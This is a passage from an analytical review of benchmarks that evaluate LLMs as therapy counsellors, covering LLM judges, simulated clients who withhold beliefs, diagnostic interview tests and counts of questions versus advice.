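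None of the 12 models reached an average of 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 3.83, followed by GLM-4.6 (3.76), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.68) and GPT-5 (3.60), and the smallest Qwen model came last with 2.16. Bigger models did not always do better. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 3.43, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 3.35. One psychologist who annotated sessions complained that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone" and avoided deeper emotional work.

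The headline result partly reflects the judge's instructions. According to the prompt, most AI therapy conversations belong between 2 and 4, with an occasional 5 and almost no 6s, so an average below 4 is roughly in line with the instructions. The rubric also describes top marks as common for ethics and very rare for AI-specific communication, and the models scored highest on ethics and lowest on communication. However, Pombal and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge because its marks were distributed most like the psychologists' marks. The low scores are therefore not arbitrary, but an average below 4 does not mean the models failed a clinical standard.

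Pombal and colleagues did more than most to check the judge. Four psychologists rated 60 sessions, in which three models each counselled the same 20 clients. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters rank the sessions, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Tau was 0.38 between the judge and the psychologists' average, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 between pairs of psychologists. The judge therefore agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

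That is a low bar, however. When two models had counselled the same client, the judge and the average psychologist picked the same winner about 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. MindEval's ranking treats the gap between 3.83 and 3.76 as statistically significant, but the significance test accounts for random variation in which sessions the judge read, not for errors in its scoring. Pombal reports in *Inside MindEval* that three different LLM judges agreed more with one another than with the psychologists, which could mean that they notice something people miss or that they make the same mistakes.

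The ranking also changed when different models played the clients or judged the sessions. When GPT-5 played the clients, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from third place to first. When GPT-5 was the judge, it ranked itself higher than the usual judge ranked it in 72% of sessions. Still, 86% to 91% of model pairs kept their order through these changes, so the test is fairly reliable at separating strong models from weak ones.

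Other results depend less on fine distinctions between models. Scores fell on every axis when sessions went from 20 turns to 40, a drop Pombal and colleagues describe as considerable. Repeating the same phrases may hurt a model's score more over twenty replies than over ten. Scores were also lower with severely depressed or anxious clients, but by at most 5%, or about 0.2 points for the leading models. Counsellors wrote more than ten sentences per turn by default, and limiting them to four raised the average score.

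The simulated clients probably made the test easier. Pombal and colleagues instructed them to disagree or deflect when their profiles required it, but the psychologists still found them too open and too quick to accept suggestions.

### Clients that psychologists corrected

Wang and colleagues put much more work into the simulated clients for CARE-Bench than a different team did for ClientCAST. They built 500 profiles from published Chinese counselling cases. Ten psychologists then chatted with each simulated client and noted where it behaved unlike a real one. Their comments were turned into an average of five rules per client. Under one rule, a disagreeable, anxious client stubbornly rejects suggestions at first and only later shows how helpless he feels. A model checks each of the client's replies against the rules before it is sent and rewrites it if necessary.

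Two psychology professionals rated simulated clients with and without the experts' rules on a seven-point scale. The rules raised authenticity from 5.85 to 6.25, and all the other ratings improved. The lowest rating was for how much the client challenged the counsellor, which rose only from 3.83 to 4.08.

GPT-4o scored the transcripts on all three scales, including items meant for the client to answer, such as "I believe counselor likes me". A different model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, had played the clients. On 100 sessions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average consistency of 0.72 with those of two psychologists. The psychologists were also reading transcripts, so this supports using GPT-4o as an observer but is little evidence that it can answer as the client would.

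DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the six models on every scale, with 3.96 out of 5 for alliance, 4.39 out of 5 for counselling skills and 2.10 for empathy on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-4o also graded its own sessions, ranking them second for skills but fifth for empathy, so its grades did not obviously favour them. Two models trained specifically for counselling had the lowest scores for skills.

The breakdown of the skills scale is more useful than the ranking because it shows a weakness that a test of warmth alone would have missed. On average, the models scored 4.15 for creating a supportive environment and 3.43 for helping the client change, and the psychologists' own ratings showed the same pattern (4.09 and 3.60). Wang and colleagues trace the weakness mainly to confrontation, or pointing out a contradiction in what the client has said, which the models tended to avoid.

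The models also scored lower with clients who were low in openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness or high in neuroticism, and with children under 12, whom they tried to reason with as they would with adults. They scored lower with male clients than with female ones. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because men are more reserved and want practical solutions, but the lower scores could equally come from a stereotype in the model that played the men, and simulated sessions can't show which explanation is right.

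### Planted probes and a tournament

A free conversation may never reach the situation a researcher wants to test, such as a client mentioning a trauma. *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scripting the client. Each session has 40 scripted turns in five phases, from building trust to ending the session, and the script includes remarks that call for a particular skill. For example, a client who says he wishes he could talk to his dead father gives the counsellor an opening for the empty-chair technique, in which a person speaks to someone absent as if they were sitting there. Four more turns are unscripted, to test whether the counsellor moves the session forward without prompting.

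The judge, DeepSeek-R1, compares two counsellors who have seen the same client and picks a winner on each of 12 dimensions. It judges empathy, engagement and diversity of wording over the whole session, and the other nine, which include reframing, trauma, crisis, ethics and memory, on the turns with planted remarks. Chen and colleagues prefer comparisons because judges tend to bunch absolute marks together.

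Twelve models competed in four rounds, each time paired with opponents that had similar records. This required 24 pairings per client, compared with 66 if every model had been paired with every other. The judge tended to favour the counsellor shown first, by 56.8% to 37.5%, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Chen and colleagues therefore split the sessions into stages and alternated which counsellor came first, which narrowed the gap to 47.4% against 46.0%.

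The wins and losses are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. If two counsellors have ratings *a* and *b*, the first should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)). GPT-5.2 came first with 143, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (138) and Claude Opus 4.5 (134). Newer versions have since replaced all three. EmoLLM came last with 44. The formula gives GPT-5.2 only a 64% chance of beating EmoLLM, but GPT-5.2 won 82% of its battles, mostly against good opponents, and EmoLLM won under 5%. The ratings seem to understate the differences between models, so they are best read as a ranking.

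Scoring each dimension separately helps distinguish sounding empathetic from counselling well. PsyLLM, a model trained for counselling, beat GPT-5.2 on empathy (139 to 131) but was far behind on therapeutic skill (93 to 166) and on moving the session forward (73 to 191).

Chen and colleagues also used the tournament results to train a small model. On 100 new clients, the trained version beat the original in 59.5% of comparisons and lost in 26%. It improved on nine dimensions but got worse at crisis handling, practical suggestions and ethics. They attribute the declines to the model losing a general-purpose model's habit of giving direct advice, and still consider it effective for therapy. They seem to give too little weight to the decline in crisis handling.

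Two experienced counsellors checked 30 cases on four dimensions. Chen and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's kappa with the counsellors was 0.96 or higher when a strong model was compared with a weak one, but about 0.57 when both models were strong, and those comparisons decide the top of the ranking. The two counsellors still agreed with each other at 0.85 when both models were strong, so they evidently saw differences that the judge missed. This undercuts Chen and colleagues' explanation that the differences were too subtle for anyone to see clearly.

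The clients are another limitation. They are mostly school students aged 13 to 17, and they steer the conversation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to assess how well the counsellor leads.

MindEval, CARE-Bench and PsychePass each judge a single session. *PsychEval* (2026) extends the treatment to 6 to 10 sessions in three stages, so the counsellor has to remember earlier sessions and plan ahead. It covers five schools of therapy and a mixed approach, and has 18 measures of the client and the counsellor. Some measures apply to every school and others to only one, so a psychodynamic counsellor should not lose marks for poor CBT. More sessions also make the test fairer, because Young and Beck leave most of the work on underlying assumptions until late in treatment. *PsychEval* is meant for training counsellors as well as testing them, so a model could learn to score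 well on its measures without counselling better, as Chen and colleagues' trained model may have done.

### Marks for finding something out

The rubrics differ in how much credit they give for material that the client has not stated.

| Test | What it scores | Who scores it | Credit for unstated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClientCAST (Wang and colleagues) | Session outcome, alliance, client's feelings | The simulated client | Indirect: the client rates the session's depth |
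| CounselingEval (Lee and colleagues) | Six CTRS items, change in PANAS | GPT-4o | Some: guided discovery and focus on key thoughts |
| Ψ-Arena (Zhu and colleagues) | 33 items from three points of view | GPT-4o as client, supervisor and counsellor | Little: one item on identifying core issues |
| MindEval (Pombal and colleagues) | Five axes, 1 to 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some: top marks for assessment require noticing underlying emotional patterns |
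| CARE-Bench (Wang and colleagues) | Alliance, empathy, counselling skills | GPT-4o | Some: one item on reflecting values and core beliefs, one on grasping what the client struggles to say |
| PsychePass (Chen and colleagues) | 12 dimensions, by comparison | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes: "discernment", or detecting unexpressed needs |

Ψ-Arena's client scale slightly discourages exploration. One of its 16 items rewards a counsellor who answers questions directly and does not "just ask me what I think". The client's prompt also has him reveal his background from round 8 onwards, so a counsellor who never asks about it will probably hear it anyway.

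PsychePass comes closest to testing discovery, but its hidden needs are fairly obvious. In one example, the client says that everyone else has fun together while he always ends up alone, and the unexpressed need is for social connection. In another, a client who feels she is never good enough has made a spreadsheet for scoring potential partners, who must reach at least 95 for looks. The winning counsellor asked whether her harshness towards herself and her high standards for others might be connected, which is a good question, but the client had already described both. The judge also assesses discernment at the planted turn, so the score doesn't depend on whether the client recognises herself in the suggestion.

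CARE-Bench may give the counsellor nothing definite to discover, because the simulated client is told to make up a reasonable answer to any question its profile doesn't cover. A judge can credit a reflection about core beliefs for sounding deep, but has no fixed belief to compare it with. MindEval gives the client model a backstory that the counsellor hasn't seen, but its rubric doesn't score how much of that story has come out by turn 20.

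## Clients who do not say what they believe: testing exploration

A test of exploration needs a client with a definite belief that the counsellor hasn't seen, and a rule for when the client may reveal it. If the client reveals the belief to every counsellor or to none, the test can't distinguish counsellors who explore well from those who don't. Research on real clients offers some guidance on a realistic rule.

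### What real clients keep back

In a 2016 survey by Blanchard and Farber, 93% of 547 therapy clients said they had lied to their therapist, and 72.6% had lied about the therapy itself. Common lies included pretending to like the therapist's comments and to find the therapy effective. Clients typically said they lied to be polite or to avoid upsetting the therapist. These lies are a problem for any test that relies on clients to say whether a session helped.

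The 93% includes anyone who had ever lied, so it is a poor guide to how often clients lie in a typical session. *Secrets in Psychotherapy* (2017) tracked 39 clients and their trainee therapists session by session, and found that clients concealed or disclosed secrets relatively rarely. But what clients hide can be serious. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covered two online samples of people who had experienced depression, suicidality, abuse or sexual assault. In one sample, 47.5% had kept at least one of these from their clinicians, and in the other, 40.0% had. Embarrassment was the most common reason in both.

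*Sex, Dishonesty, and Psychotherapy* (Love, 2019) reports a survey of 798 clients that included a question about what would make people more open about the topic they found hardest to discuss honestly. They could choose several answers. Of the 500 whose topic was not sexual, 44% said they would be more honest if the therapist asked about it directly. About 31% wanted to know that the therapist wouldn't overreact, 30% would be more honest if they felt that dishonesty was blocking their progress, and 27% if they trusted the therapist more. Only 16% chose a warmer therapist, and 12% said they would not be more honest under any circumstances. These are clients' guesses about themselves, and nobody tested whether direct questions would have worked. Still, they suggest that asking directly would draw out more than warmth, which conversational scores reward heavily.

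Those clients knew what they were hiding, but others struggle to put their inner life into words. Alexithymia is a marked difficulty in identifying and describing one's feelings. *Psychological Treatments for Alexithymia*, a 2024 review, puts its prevalence at about 10% of people worldwide, but it is much more common in some clinics. *Improvement of alexithymia in patients treated in mental health services* (Sayar, Wilberg and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,019 patients in Norwegian services for personality disorders, and 53% reported high levels and 20% moderate levels. Such a patient may well answer "What did that mean to you?" with an honest "I don't know". The patients improved moderately, but their treatment lasted 15 months on average. Because alexithymia concerns feelings, these figures are only indirect evidence of how many people can't state a belief.

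### Simulated clients who know themselves too well

Simulated clients tend to be more self-aware and open than real ones. Kim and colleagues asked three counselling experts to review 20 sessions in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played both client and counsellor. The experts commented on how the client differed from a real one. Of their comments, 36% concerned excessive self-awareness, 26% openness about experiences, 19% openness to any suggestion and 11% how quickly the client's emotions changed.

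Telling the model to be guarded seems to help only a little. Kim and colleagues tried this with three prompts in different styles, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the clients from 1 to 5 on openness and metacognition (awareness of one's own thoughts and feelings). Clients prompted to be realistic averaged 5.0 on both, while clients prompted to be closed and unaware still averaged 4.28 for openness and 4.15 for metacognition. The same small model played the clients and rated them, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but they are consistent with what the experts noticed.

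Newer models have not entirely solved the problem. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, play the patients from 30 psychiatric case records. Psychology experts interviewed the simulated patients and flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 interviews and artificial expression in 12.

### How MindVoyager hides a belief

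MindVoyager withholds information about the client from the client model instead of asking the model to conceal it. Kim and colleagues divide a client's CCD into two parts. The external part, *E*, contains what the client can easily report, in this case three situations and his reactions to each. The internal part, *I*, contains the history, beliefs and coping strategies behind them. The whole diagram is *G* = *E* ∪ *I*. Each element is either masked or unmasked, and the client model can draw only on the unmasked ones.

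Two traits control how difficult the client is. Openness determines *N*, the number of situations the client can discuss from the start. The internal part starts out masked for everyone, and metacognition determines *l*, the number of turns between the client's chances to become aware of it. At the easy level, *N* is 3 and *l* is 1. At the hard level, *N* is 1 and *l* is 3. A normal level lies between them.

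During the session, another model, the mediator, rates two things from 1 to 5. Every four turns it rates rapport, mainly from how openly the client has been talking. A rating of 4 or more adds 1 to *N*, which unmasks another situation. Every *l* turns it rates whether the counsellor has asked a question that helps the client explore. A rating of 4 or more unmasks the entire internal part. GPT-4o-mini serves as both client and mediator, and a session has at most 15 turns.

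Kim and colleagues then calculate two scores. The first is the cognitive diagram exposure rate (CDER):

CDER = (number of sessions in which all of *G* is revealed) / (total number of sessions)

This is all or nothing, so a session with one element still masked counts as a failure. The second is the induced diagram similarity score (IDSS):

IDSS = semantic_matching(*I*, *I*_pred)

Here *I*_pred is the version of the internal part that a language model extracts from the finished transcript. The matching function compares each extracted element with the true one. Exposure shows whether the client was able to talk about the belief, and similarity shows whether anything like it appeared in the conversation.

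### A session with Alex

Kim and colleagues print excerpts from sessions with a client called Alex. He has the same history of substance abuse and the same core belief, "I am out of control", as the man who missed his alarm. Alex has been invited to his cousin's wedding. He expects that people will ask him questions he can't answer and that his mother will be ashamed of him, so he has ignored the invitation and his family's calls. If he starts on the hard setting, the client model can use only the wedding from the diagram.

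GPT-4o, playing the counsellor, asks how it can help. Alex says he doesn't really know and doesn't usually talk about this sort of thing. The counsellor reassures him and asks how he feels about the wedding. Later, Alex hesitantly agrees that a suggestion might be worth trying, and the counsellor tells him that this is a safe space. In a second version, where Alex has more metacognition, he explains early on that he doesn't want to go because people will ask him questions, and he ends by saying maybe he can handle it. Both sessions sound kind and end hopefully, but Alex doesn't mention feeling out of control in either excerpt.

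The counsellor could instead have asked, "If your mother were ashamed of you at the wedding, what would that say about you?" If the mediator rated this question 4, the client model would receive Alex's history, his rules about avoiding stress, his habit of keeping away from his family and his core belief. Alex could then talk about all of it, but only if the conversation gave him a reason to. A follow-up question might lead him to connect the wedding with his drinking. If the counsellor moved on to a breathing exercise, the belief might never come up, yet the internal part would still count as exposed. Exposing the whole diagram would also take two good rapport ratings, which unmask the other two situations. With a check every four turns, a 15-turn session has only three chances to earn them.

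### Six models, two rankings

Kim and colleagues tested six counsellors, all now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and CAMEL. They also rated the sessions on six CTRS items and reported the scores on a scale that appears to run to 100.

| Model | Full exposure, easy | Full exposure, hard | CTRS, hard | Exposure rank, hard | CTRS rank, hard | Squared difference |
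|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 97.96% | 81.47 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.96% | 93.88% | 95.42 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.84% | 61.22% | 82.60 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.59% | 57.14% | 86.62 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| CAMEL | 77.55% | 55.10% | 83.05 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.31% | 44.90% | 78.80 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Llama-3.1-70B exposed the full diagram in nearly every hard session but came fifth on the CTRS. Spearman's rank correlation, like the Kendall's tau that MindEval used, is 1 when two rankings are identical. It equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the six models on the hard setting, the squared differences between the exposure and CTRS ranks add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/210, or about 0.26. It is about 0.61 on the normal setting and only 0.09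 on the easy setting.

Kim and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations are not sufficient to measure exploration. They may well be right, but six models can't establish it, because with so few a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The low correlations also depend on one model, Llama-3.1-70B. Without it, the two rankings largely agree, and the correlation among the other five models rises to 0.70 on the hard setting and 0.90 on the easy one.

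The comparison is also slightly unfair to the CTRS, because two of its six items, guided discovery and focus on key cognitions, already concern exploration. Comparing exposure with those two alone would have been more informative. Neither measure seems to penalise a fixed routine. Claude 3.5 Haiku varied its techniques less from client to client than any other model, yet it came first on the CTRS and second on exposure.

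### Exposed but seldom spoken

The similarity scores were much lower than the exposure rates. Averaged over the four kinds of internal element, they ranged from about 13 to 22 out of 100 across all models and settings. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that counsellors can uncover a client's beliefs fairly easily but have trouble getting the client to elaborate on them.

The scores look like percentages of elements that matched, although Kim and colleagues describe them as cosine similarities between embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text. Several models scored exactly 0 for coping strategies, which would be very odd for an average of such similarities. GPT-4o-mini's four scores on the easy setting are 24.24, 27.27, 9.09 and 0, exactly the percentages that 8, 9, 3 and 0 matches out of 33 would give.

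The exposure rates fit 49 hard sessions per model, and GPT-4o-mini exposed the internal part in 33 of them, the same number its "easy" similarity scores imply. The other five models show the same match, and the "hard" similarity scores likewise match the easy sessions. Kim and colleagues therefore seem to have scored similarity only in sessions where the mediator had already unmasked the beliefs, and to have swapped the easy and hard labels. If so, something matching the client's core belief appeared in 56 of the 294 hard sessions, or 19%. For Llama-3.1-70B it appeared in 14 of 49, although the mediator had unmasked the belief in 48.

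The counsellors may not be solely responsible for this. The client model is prompted to imply its beliefs rather than state them, which probably lowers the match even after a good question. The match could also be too high, because the model that extracts *I*_pred reads both sides of the transcript. A counsellor who announces "You believe you are out of control" might get credit for a belief the client never voiced, though Young and Beck would count the announcement as a fault.

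### How the mediator decides

The exposure rate depends on the mediator's approval, so it is partly another score from an LLM judge. The mediator's standard for a good question is also hard to apply to a client who doesn't yet know his beliefs. A question earns a 4 only if it leads to "a clear shift in self-awareness", but the client model has no access to the beliefs until the mediator gives that 4, so any insight the client shows before then has to be improvised.

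Repeated checks make exposure easier than the standard suggests, because one approval is enough to unmask the internal part. Suppose the mediator approved 20% of the time, regardless of the client. With 15 checks in an easy session, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. With 5 checks in a hard session, it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. GPT-4o-mini's actual rates for the internal part were 94% and 67%. The calculation treats checks on the same conversation as independent, which they aren't, so the close match may be partly luck. Even so, a hard client could look harder simply because the counsellor gets fewer checks.

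The mediator seems to rate language models generously. According to the rapport rubric, a 4 or 5 occurs in roughly 20% to 30% of typical sessions. On the hard setting, a counsellor needs two such ratings to unmask all the situations, and every model did this in at least 79% of sessions. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate human counselling. Good sessions averaged 3.61 for the session as a whole and 2.87 for the counsellor's utterances, compared with 2.24 and 2.18 for poor ones. The ratings therefore distinguish good counselling from bad, but both averages for good human counselling are below the 4 that the mediator requires, while Llama-3.1-70B reached that level in almost every session. It may have asked better questions than the human counsellors, or it may have asked the kind of questions that a language model rates highly.

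GPT-4o-mini, one of the six counsellors, was judged by a copy of itself. As a counsellor, it exposed more than the larger GPT-4o on every setting, which could reflect the judge's preference for its own style, although two models from other companies did better still. Anyone repeating the test would also have to choose how often the mediator checks questioning. Kim and colleagues' main text gives every three turns on the hard setting, but their appendix gives every two turns for clients with low metacognition.

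The best evidence for the method comes from three psychology experts who compared its clients with those of Patient-Ψ, an earlier simulator for training clinicians that also supplied the belief diagrams. They found MindVoyager's client more humanlike in 72% of easy comparisons, 82% of normal ones and 92% of hard ones. Withholding the beliefs from the model apparently makes a guarded client more convincing. But no real clients took part, so nobody knows whether a question that satisfies the mediator would help a person discover anything.

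### Revealing only what the question asks for

*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) releases information without first judging how good a question is. In its diagnostic test, a doctor model interviews a simulated patient for up to 20 turns and then names a disorder. The patient has a hidden profile listing symptoms, their duration and their effect on daily life. Each item comes with a description prepared in advance in the patient's everyday words.

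After each question, the simulator identifies which item in the patient's profile the question targets and passes only that item to the model that writes the patient's reply. The reply can't give away other symptoms because that model never receives them. If the question doesn't target anything in the profile, the patient expresses uncertainty or denies having the problem. Shin and colleagues built 345 patients this way, 15 for each of 23 disorders.

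The doctor model also has to list the diagnoses it considers possible at every turn. Shin and colleagues compare this list with the disorders that fit what the patient has revealed so far, using the Jaccard index (the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number on either list). A separate question-targeting score, from 0 to 1, gives credit for questions that would help separate the remaining candidates or that cover something required for one of them. Asking again about something already settled gets no credit. The results below are with GPT-5.6 Terra as both patient and judge.

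| Doctor model | Question targeting (0–1) | Patient replies before diagnosis | Share of required evidence collected | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 8.41 | 0.69 | 75.94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 15.06 | 0.73 | 73.91% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.55 | 7.30 | 0.67 | 71.14% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.32 | 11.50 | 0.58 | 46.09% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 19.37 | 0.63 | 41.45% |

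GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 took twice as long and collected somewhat more of the evidence. Llama 3.3 70B used nearly all its turns and asked the most poorly targeted questions. A closely related Llama model ranked first for exposure in MindVoyager. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that MindVoyager's mediator rewarded the wrong questions, but it is a reason to check.

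In 30% of its interviews, Llama 3.3 70B reached a wrong diagnosis for which it had gathered enough supporting evidence. A counsellor could make a similar mistake by settling early on a belief and then collecting remarks that fit it. MindVoyager wouldn't detect this during the session, because its mediator rates the questions without comparing the counsellor's theory of the client with the true diagram.

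To check their scores, Shin and colleagues had two psychiatrists rate 351 of the questions. Question targeting had a correlation of 0.46 with those ratings but only 0.06 with the psychiatrists' ratings of the diagnosis lists, so it seems to measure something specific to questioning, if only moderately well. It doesn't measure tact, and Shin and colleagues left out empathy and rapport, which they acknowledge can affect how much a real patient discloses. In DIPSY, a brusque doctor who asks about suicidal thoughts in the first minute gets the same information as a considerate one who waits.

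Mohammadi and colleagues handle disclosure in a way that fits Love's findings better. Their method, PsyCPG, turns a case record into a list of facts and gives each fact a disclosure level. The patient may volunteer a fact, mention it when the topic comes up, reveal it only when asked directly, or withhold it at first because it is sensitive. Experts who interviewed patients built this way flagged excessive disclosure in 3 of 30 interviews, compared with 11 when the model was given only the case record. They flagged artificial expression in 2 interviews, compared with 12. Some leakage remains because the model still has every fact and must follow instructions about when to use it.

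The more reserved patients were also easier to diagnose. The experts' first diagnosis was correct for 29 of these 30 patients, compared with 24 of those played from the raw record. This may be because PsyCPG adds details written with the diagnosis in mind, which could make its patients fit their diagnoses more neatly than real patients do.

### Interviews with 101 people

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested their interviewers on 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Of these, 52 talked to GPT-5.6 Terra with a plain interviewing prompt. The other 49 talked to PsyCIRA, which gives the same model a private notepad, 60 expert-written guides to interviewing situations, and reference material on diagnosis. Two psychologists rated the transcripts without knowing which interviewer had produced them.

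PsyCIRA scored higher for rapport and conversational flow. On a scale of communication skills, it averaged 2.65 out of 3, against 2.51 for the plain prompt. But it scored lower for diagnostic inquiry, at 3.53 out of 5 against 3.68. These differences are small, and the two groups had different people in them, so PsyCIRA may not be worse at inquiry. Still, a test that scored only how the conversation felt would have shown a clear improvement. With simulated patients, PsyCIRA's advantage also came mostly from rapport and flow, while the two interviewers' ratings for inquiry were similar.

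A drawback of interviewing real people instead of simulated clients is that no one has a list of what they could have revealed. The psychologists read the transcripts but did not interview the volunteers, so if a volunteer hid a drinking problem and the interviewer never asked about it, the psychologists might have seen no trace of it. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the experts and the system can agree while both lack the same important fact. TalkToAlba, another system they describe, assessed 303 people for nine disorders, and its results were compared with diagnoses that participants said they had received. Those diagnoses are an outside reference, but they are self-reported and do not cover participants' beliefs.

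### Symptoms and beliefs

Symptoms are easier to test for than beliefs. A diagnostic manual lists the symptoms of each disorder, so the interviewer knows what to look for and the scorer can tell whether they found it. Patients generally know whether they sleep badly and roughly when it started. They may be too embarrassed to say so, but asking directly is usually good technique, and a plain "yes" is a useful answer.

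A CBT therapist has no list of what a particular client believes about himself. If the therapist asks "Do you believe you are out of control?" and that is the right belief, a rule like DIPSY's would reveal it immediately, even though the client has done nothing to find it. A good therapist usually uncovers a belief gradually, through several questions, and a rule that matches one question to one belief would give the earlier questions no credit.

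DIPSY's method could still be adapted to beliefs if the simulated client revealed them in stages. He would mention the missed alarm when asked about his morning, and say "My whole day is written off now" when asked what he thought. He could state the core belief only after the counsellor asked what that thought meant to him. The scorer would then have to check that the client had put the belief into words himself rather than just agreeing with the counsellor's wording.

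## What the models do in a session: questions, advice and resistant clients

An LLM judge's mark for exploration is an opinion about how a session went. Researchers can also count how often the counsellor asked questions, reflected back what the client said, explained or gave advice. These counts don't show whether the counsellor did any of this well, but a warm tone does little to inflate them, and researchers can compare them with counts from human sessions.

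### How coders label what a counsellor says

Coders label each utterance by what it does. In the reply about the alarm, "that sounds really hard" is sympathy and moving the alarm is advice. "What did that mean to you?" is an open question, because the client can't answer it with a yes or no. A reflection restates what the client has said. A simple reflection stays close to his words ("You missed work again on Tuesday"), while a complex one adds something he implied ("You're starting to wonder whether you can trust yourself"). Telling him how alcohol disrupts sleep would be psychoeducation.

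Motivational interviewing has its own coding scheme, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). According to *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), coders count each type of utterance in a random 20-minute segment and give the whole session four marks from 1 to 5. A counsellor with 12 reflections and 8 questions has a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.5. Higher ratios are generally better in this style of counselling, so a counsellor can do badly by asking too many questions.

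*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts what therapists say into ten "moves", and one turn can contain several. It codes the question "What evidence supports that idea?" as a challenge rather than an inquiry because it tests a belief. Five psychologists labelled the same transcripts, and their agreement (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.71 for inquiry but only 0.34 for challenge. Counts of inquiries are therefore fairly dependable, but counts of challenges are much less so.

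### Early models and their advice

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first studies to count LLM counsellors' behaviours on a large scale. It used 259 human motivational interviewing sessions that experts had already sorted into high and low quality. The researchers used a GPT-based classifier to identify 13 therapist behaviours in these sessions and in replies from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. In some tests the models wrote a single reply within a human session, and in others they counselled a simulated client throughout.

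Therapists in high-quality human sessions asked about the client's experiences 9.9 percentage points more often than those in low-quality sessions, and offered solutions 9.2 points less often. GPT-4 offered solutions 31.9 points more often than the average therapist, well above even the low-quality sessions, and asked about experiences 14.2 points less often. When clients shared negative emotions, its rate of problem-solving was 18.1 points above the human average. But all four models also reflected more than the average therapist, as good therapists do, and reflected on clients' needs and strengths even more often than therapists in the high-quality sessions.

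The classifier made many mistakes. Its F1 score for therapist behaviour was 0.58, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. That many mistakes make small differences doubtful, but probably not one of 30 points. Chiu and colleagues also point out that they measured what the models did and when, but not how skilfully the models did it.

When told to ask more about experiences, GPT-4 did so in 57.0% of its replies, up from 29.9%, which is probably more than in the good human sessions. A similar instruction cut its problem-solving from 47.6% to 26.5%. The other three models followed such instructions less reliably. The number of questions therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and a developer may be able to increase it by adding a sentence to the prompt.

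In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave therapists and chatbots the same client messages, taken from two scripts of five or six messages each. One script was about a man whose family objected to his girlfriend, and the other was about a person with depression and social anxiety who became suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies, as did the May 2024 versions of seven chatbots, and two researchers coded them.

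| Average over both scripts | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught or explained | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots' longer replies may explain some of their extra suggestions and reassurance. But longer replies also left more room for questions, and the chatbots asked about half as many as the therapists did. The therapists noticed how few questions the chatbots asked when they read three of their conversations. One remarked that nobody had found out whether the man had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago.

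The client's next message was already written, so the therapists' questions went unanswered. This makes the comparison fair, but the counts can't show whether the questions would have uncovered anything. Giving less advice is not always better, either. When the second client became suicidal, the therapists wanted firm instructions and direct questions about plans and means, and they found the chatbots too vague. The chatbots gave advice at the wrong moments, which a single total for advice would not show.

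### Whether newer models ask more

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) studied four models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model advised seven simulated people who had learned that day of a relative's dementia diagnosis, for a total of 28 conversations with up to ten turns per side. GPT-4.1 also played the people seeking help, and GPT-5.4 rated the conversations.

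All four models wrote more than the simulated clients they were advising, from an average of 1.79 times as much for DeepSeek to 3.26 times for Mistral. The models' turns averaged 276 to 587 words, so the clients must have written roughly 150 to 190 words at a time. The ratios would probably be higher with a distressed person who types two lines. All four models also offered solutions before exploring the situation, Mistral about 4.3 times per conversation and the others once or less. Practitioners of motivational interviewing call this urge to put things right the "righting reflex". It can provoke reactance, which is resistance to advice that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose.

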